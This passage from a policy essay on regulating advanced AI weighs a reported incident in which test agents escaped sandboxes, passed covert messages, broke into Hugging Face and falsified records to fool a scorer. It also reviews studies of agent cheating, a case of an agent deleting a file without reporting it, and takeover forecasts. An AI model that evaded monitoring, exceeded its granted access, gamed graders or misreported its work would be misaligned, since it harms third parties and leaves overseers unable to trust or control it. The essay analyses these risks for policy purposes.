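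Some narrow products do badly on severity, however. One example is the drug-design model that listed more than 40,000 poisons within hours. A narrow system can do only a few jobs, but it can still cause severe harm in one of them. A few narrow products therefore need limits on access, though most need only the ordinary law for the industry that uses them.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

Frontier models are harder to classify. Their severity depends partly on uplift, meaning how much they add to people's ability to cause harm. Anthropic's Mythos showed a large effect in hacking, while the biology trials gave mixed results. The best evidence of 2026 on controllability comes from an accident.

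In July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string, or "flag", as proof. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments that were cut off from the internet and meant to be cut off from each other.

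The agents could install software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. On July 8 some of them began using its folder names to leave each other messages, and over the next few days they exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. They found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had left in public. On July 11 an agent ran its first command on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours the agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

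Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had exercises that were impossible because of a mistake in the benchmark. Within hours they worked out how to generate any flag, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up this transcript check, so the flags they already had would have passed.

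The incident can be put to the four questions about controllability:

- **Detection** was poor at OpenAI. One of its teams had seen agents using an earlier message board in May. On June 27 an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was probing the network, and they advised that it need not stop. OpenAI received the alert that led it to the July attack on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.
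- **Stopping** the agents was possible once people decided to do it. OpenAI blocked the exercises on July 20 and reported the research models shut down by July 23, though it found another version still running on July 29.
- **Containment** failed. After the agents took over Artifactory in late June, OpenAI closed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on July 7. Agents were communicating by a new route the next day. On July 19 another unreleased model used material left over from the attack to regain administrator access.
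- **Reversal** was mostly feasible. The companies could replace passwords and rebuild servers, but agents had posted some private data in public places, and nobody can be sure of recalling every copy.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has improved its alerting so that serious alarms reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. This is a sensible fix because the worst of the attack took 13 hours over a weekend.

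None of this came close to a catastrophe as California's SB 53 defines it. Nobody died, and the agents were trying to pass a test. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched used the message board. OpenAI says the monitoring on its commercial products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. The models also ran on the company's own computers, so it could shut them down. The investigation was limited because the investigators relied on often unreliable AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and because OpenAI could redact their report.

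Still, the incident weakens one argument for regulating only uses. Ng thought a model still under test posed a vanishingly small danger, but here an unreleased model broke into another company before anyone had built a product from it. His estimate also depended on other AI systems noticing and stopping a rogue one, but hundreds of copies of two models cooperated. Both models came from the same developer, so their cooperation is weak evidence about whether a competitor's system would have raised the alarm.

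The severity of a similar escape would depend on what the agents were trying to do and what they could reach. Agents that used the same skills against a hospital network or a power grid could kill people. The July escape is evidence that agents have these skills and that one leading company's containment was weak, but not that a model would choose such a target.

### How often agents cheat

One incident can't show how common such behaviour is. On December 1 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of test runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another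 team was using and finished without reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) reports much higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8 percent. The margins of error are wide. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1 percent, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8, so small gaps among the lowest rates may be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it sells private ones to AI developers.

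The most useful finding is that cheating rates range from under 1 percent to over 60 percent across models. Cheating might look unavoidable if every model did it half the time, but this range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce it, which favours standards over a ban. However, some of the low rates may come from models that have learned to recognise a test and behave well in it.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking exercises and found that 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating. Instructions not to cheat, with increasingly severe warnings, cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more when warned. The figures look lower in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real programming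 sessions. Serious evasion of monitoring and serious misreporting of success each appeared in about 2 percent of them.

Gray Swan files its cheating test under "loss of control", one of its catastrophic risks. The connection is indirect, because a cheating rate measures how often agents misbehave, not how many people might die, and most of the misbehaviour is trivial. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 user complaints about agents. It rated 40.7 percent as doing no real damage and 121, or 3.4 percent, as causing irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified and were sorted by an AI model, and people seldom post about an agent that behaved well. But they suggest that counting incidents without grading them by severity would greatly exaggerate the danger.

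Rates for agents working alone may understate how often agents cheat, because agents copy each other. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had visibly rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

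A risk limit that assumes failures are independent can underestimate how many agents will fail together. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1 percent chance of joining an attack, about seven would join, but about 700 joined the attack at Hugging Face.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, made the best-known case against treating advanced AI as a special danger. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They don't mean it is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

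Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an invention affects society only after companies have turned it into products, people have adopted them, and organisations have changed how they work. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange the machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes are most dangerous, because hospitals and power companies won't hand over important decisions to a system that hasn't proved reliable. This delay would give regulators time to respond.

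The second step distinguishes ability from power. A clever system can do great harm only if it has access to money, machines or networks, and people decide how much access to give it. They can use audits, monitoring, narrow permissions and automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other hazardous systems. Against misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defences downstream of the model, for example in email filters and software that finds security holes before criminals do.

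They therefore recommend *resilience*, which means making society better at absorbing and recovering from any kind of harm. They think restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies could make matters worse. If thousands of hospitals depend on one of three permitted models, a single flaw can affect all of them. The companies gain power, and outside researchers find it harder to discover the flaws. Enforcing the restriction might also require intrusive surveillance.

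These drawbacks are serious, but they apply more to licensing than to a ban. Licensing concentrates a technology among the licence holders, whereas nobody would have superintelligence under an effective ban.

In a companion essay of September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warned against adopting their view merely because OpenAI's GPT-5 had been a disappointment, since one product is poor evidence about the course of a technology. For the same reason, one break-in is not enough to abandon the view. In February 2026 they and several colleagues proposed measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). If agents are often capable of a job but don't do it consistently, careful employers will wait to adopt them, much as the theory predicts.

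The Hugging Face incident supports part of their account. Shared credentials, an alert that staff judged harmless and slow escalation are ordinary security failures that engineers know how to fix. But slow adoption offered no protection, because the agents did their damage in a laboratory, before any hospital or power company had to decide whether to trust them. The agents also obtained access that nobody had chosen to give them, which suggests that the distinction between ability and power is weaker when an AI can break into computers.

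The stronger objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is that resilience depends on surviving the first failure, and an accident that left humanity permanently out of control would allow no second attempt. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That suggestion may be correct, but it has no bearing on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

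### The case for a ban on superintelligence

That worry led the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks, to publish the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement's demand for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

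Under the Statement, nobody could build superintelligence until scientists generally agreed that it was safe, which puts the burden of proof on developers. Sunstein's objection that strong precaution can forbid every option is weaker here than usual, because not building superintelligence would keep the world roughly as it is and leave other AI available.

It is harder to see how anyone would meet the condition. The Statement doesn't say how many scientists make a consensus or what they should accept as proof. Nobody can test control of a superintelligence before one exists. Researchers can test some parts of the problem on weaker systems, such as whether monitors catch a model trying to deceive them. But success there may not carry over, because a more capable system could find tricks its testers hadn't thought of.

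The urgency depends on how soon the danger might arrive. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

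The reasoning is roughly that a developer can reward only the behaviour that a grader scores well, and a sufficiently able model can raise its score either by doing the work or by fooling the grader. A more able model has more ways to fool the grader, and in the extreme it could seize control of the grading, the computers and the people who might switch it off. The July agents went part of the way towards this, on a small scale. They cooperated to deceive a scorer, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successfully falsified records of their commands.

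The step from cheating on benchmarks to taking over the world remains a forecast. Cheating on a benchmark takes far less ability than defeating every government, and training that reduces cheating, as it may have done for GPT-6.2 Astra, might also reduce the larger risk. Christiano gave no percentage, so his warning can't be compared directly with Ng's hypothetical ceiling of 1 in 10 million over a century, but the two are clearly very far apart. A legislator can't usefully average them and has to decide which steps in each argument are believable.

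### What the September bill would ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause work on advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The ban would be stricter than the Statement in one respect. It includes no condition for lifting the prohibition, so a later Congress would have to repeal it.

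The definition has two alternative parts, and the sponsors appear to have narrowed the first during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published on September 3, covered any system with abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to have them. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill as introduced covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks.

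The September 3 wording arguably covered products already on sale. Current models write, translate and program at least as well as most people, which is a fairly broad range of tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match humans at most mental work. A prosecutor could have cited his statement to argue that the wording covered Astra. The planned agency would also have had to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so a broad reading could have ended services that hundreds of millions of people use.

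"Beats" is narrower than "match", but it leaves two ambiguities, the first being which humans count. A typical adult can't translate Hungarian, write software or read an X-ray, so a model can beat that person in most domains while losing to a specialist in each. The Statement avoids this problem by describing superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

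The other question is how to count domains. Suppose officials list ten domains and a model beats people in five, including programming. The model is legal because five is not most of ten. If officials then split programming into writing, testing and repairing code, and the model beats people at all three, it beats them in seven of twelve domains and becomes illegal, although the model hasn't changed.

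The second part of the definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which is much closer to the danger that worries the sponsors. It would also cover a system that was superhuman in only a few fields, if those were the fields needed for such a plan. But nobody can safely test whether a system has this ability, and the answer depends on the system's access as well as its skill. The same model might be harmless on an isolated computer but able to carry out the plan if it controlled factories and communications.

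Casar said Congress should ban AI systems "too powerful to control", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. His standard is controllability, but the first part of the definition compares skill. The ban would therefore cover a brilliant system that reliably shuts down when ordered, but might not cover a mediocre one that evades such orders. The sponsors' summary does list subverting shutdown commands among the abilities the new agency would have to remove. Testers can look for that ability in a finished model without deciding what counts as a domain.

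S. 2938, another Senate bill, includes both superhuman performance and long-term autonomous operation in its definition of superintelligence, according to Congress Docket. Autonomy is at least relevant to whether people can intervene.

### Checking before the system exists

A ban on building something has to apply before the thing is finished. This is feasible for mirror bacteria because building them involves recognisable steps, such as making a complete mirror genome, that few people need for anything else. No such steps are known for superintelligence. A company that wanted to build it would collect data, buy chips and train a model, just as it would to build a better office assistant.

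Developers can partly predict a model's average performance from smaller training runs, but they predict particular abilities much less well. They could test a model at intervals during training and stop at a threshold set well below superintelligence. This might work if abilities grow gradually between tests and the tests reveal them. It would fail if a later stage of training, or a new set of software tools, suddenly made the model much more capable.

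Criminal penalties add to the uncertainty. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But someone who builds a bomb knows what it is, and inspectors can measure enriched uranium, whereas an AI engineer might learn that a model was illegal only from the test results. Courts would probably want proof that a defendant knew or took an obvious risk. Companies might respond by staying far below the legal threshold, so the ban would in practice deter work that it doesn't prohibit.

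The bill deals with part of this problem through a pause with a measurable threshold. The pause would apply at once to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same level as the European threshold. This threshold has the faults of any compute ceiling when used as a stopping point.

The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Neither condition depends on what anyone has learned about controlling AI. An administration that disliked the industry could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one that liked it could shorten it by filling them quickly and writing weak rules. The biology suspension of 2025 outlasted its deadline in a similar way.

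A long pause could also delay safety research, as some of the pauses in biology did. METR, for example, learned how agents coordinate by studying the transcripts of an unreleased frontier model. An exemption for contained experiments would help, but containment can fail, as it did with the July models.

### Rival countries

The most common objection to any such law is that other countries would continue development. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones didn't, the United States might lose its lead and the world would still face superintelligence, built by people outside American jurisdiction.

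The sponsors respond by proposing to make a worldwide prohibition the aim of American foreign policy, supported by alliances and export controls. Some heads of AI companies have said they would accept a joint halt. In early 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Such promises are easy for a chief executive to make because they depend on everyone else. To meet their condition, each country would need a way to check on the others, which is currently missing.

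Another reply doesn't depend on diplomacy. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first is in as much danger as the rest, so winning the race brings no advantage. The objection is persuasive only if control is reasonably likely, or if the race is about less advanced systems, where a lead in hacking or weapons design is useful. The objection is therefore stronger against the bill's pause on advanced AI than against its ban on superintelligence.

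Even a ban in one country could delay superintelligence. If American companies would build it in five years and their nearest foreign rivals in seven, an effective American ban would give everyone two more years. The value of that delay depends on how people use the time and on whether a foreign developer would be more or less careful than an American one.

### Lost benefits

Another objection is that superintelligence might cure diseases that people can't, so more people would die with every year of delay. Supporters of a ban can answer that narrow products and existing models would continue to improve medicine. That is true under the Statement, which doesn't restrict ordinary AI tools, but less true under the bill, which would pause work on more advanced versions of today's models.

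Gardiner's argument for preparing for the worst case applies only if people care little about the benefits they would give up. Someone dying of a disease that a superintelligence might cure could reasonably care a great deal about those benefits.

A rough calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, or 6 million a year, but might also kill all 8 billion people. Delaying it by a year then saves more lives than it costs if the extra year lowers the chance of that disaster by more than:

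6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00075

That is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Anyone who finds Christiano's warning even slightly credible should accept the delay, provided that researchers would use it to make the technology safer. Ng's figure implies that the delay should be refused, because the whole risk he allows for is thousands of times smaller than the reduction required. If researchers learned nothing during the year, the delay would only postpone the same risk, and 6 million avoidable deaths would occur in the meantime.

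A permanent ban is harder to justify on these figures. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 100, the expected death toll from building superintelligence is 80 million, and a ban that failed to save 6 million people a year would lead to more deaths than that after about 13 years. This favours the Statement's conditional prohibition over the bill's permanent one. However, the calculation counts only people alive today, and someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent could accept a far longer ban.
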